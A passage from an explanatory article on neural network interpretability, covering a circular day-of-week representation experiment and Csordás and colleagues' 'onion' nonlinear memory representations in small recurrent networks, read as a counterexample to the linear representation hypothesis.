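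They then moved the state halfway towards the next day and asked the model at what hour a train leaves. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a step of the same length off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. A rotation that maps each day to another would work equally well for seven points and for a continuous ring.

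### Onions

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a feature that a linear map cannot read. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state, to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, add up the vectors of all the symbols and mark each symbol's position by the size of its vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion because the network has to remove the largest layer before it can read the next.

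Storing the digits 3, 1 and 4 as the number 3.14 works in a similar way. Changing the middle digit from 1 to 5 always adds 0.4, whatever the other digits are. But no linear map can extract the middle digit. It would have to give 1 for both 3.14 and 5.14, and therefore for every number between them, including 4.54, whose middle digit is 5. The number line of trumpeters and guitarists has the same structure.

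Csordás and colleagues changed symbols in the networks' memory by adding suitably scaled differences between symbol vectors. These edits succeeded 83% of the time in networks with 48 dimensions and 87% of the time in networks with 64. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked in these smaller networks, but always worked in networks with 1,024 dimensions.

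Csordás and colleagues present the onion as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues classify it the same way. The onion contradicts the separation claim but is compatible with a constant shift and with states that are sums of vectors. Csordás and colleagues did not test any transformers, but they suspect that large language models might also develop onions, because they have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few dimensions.
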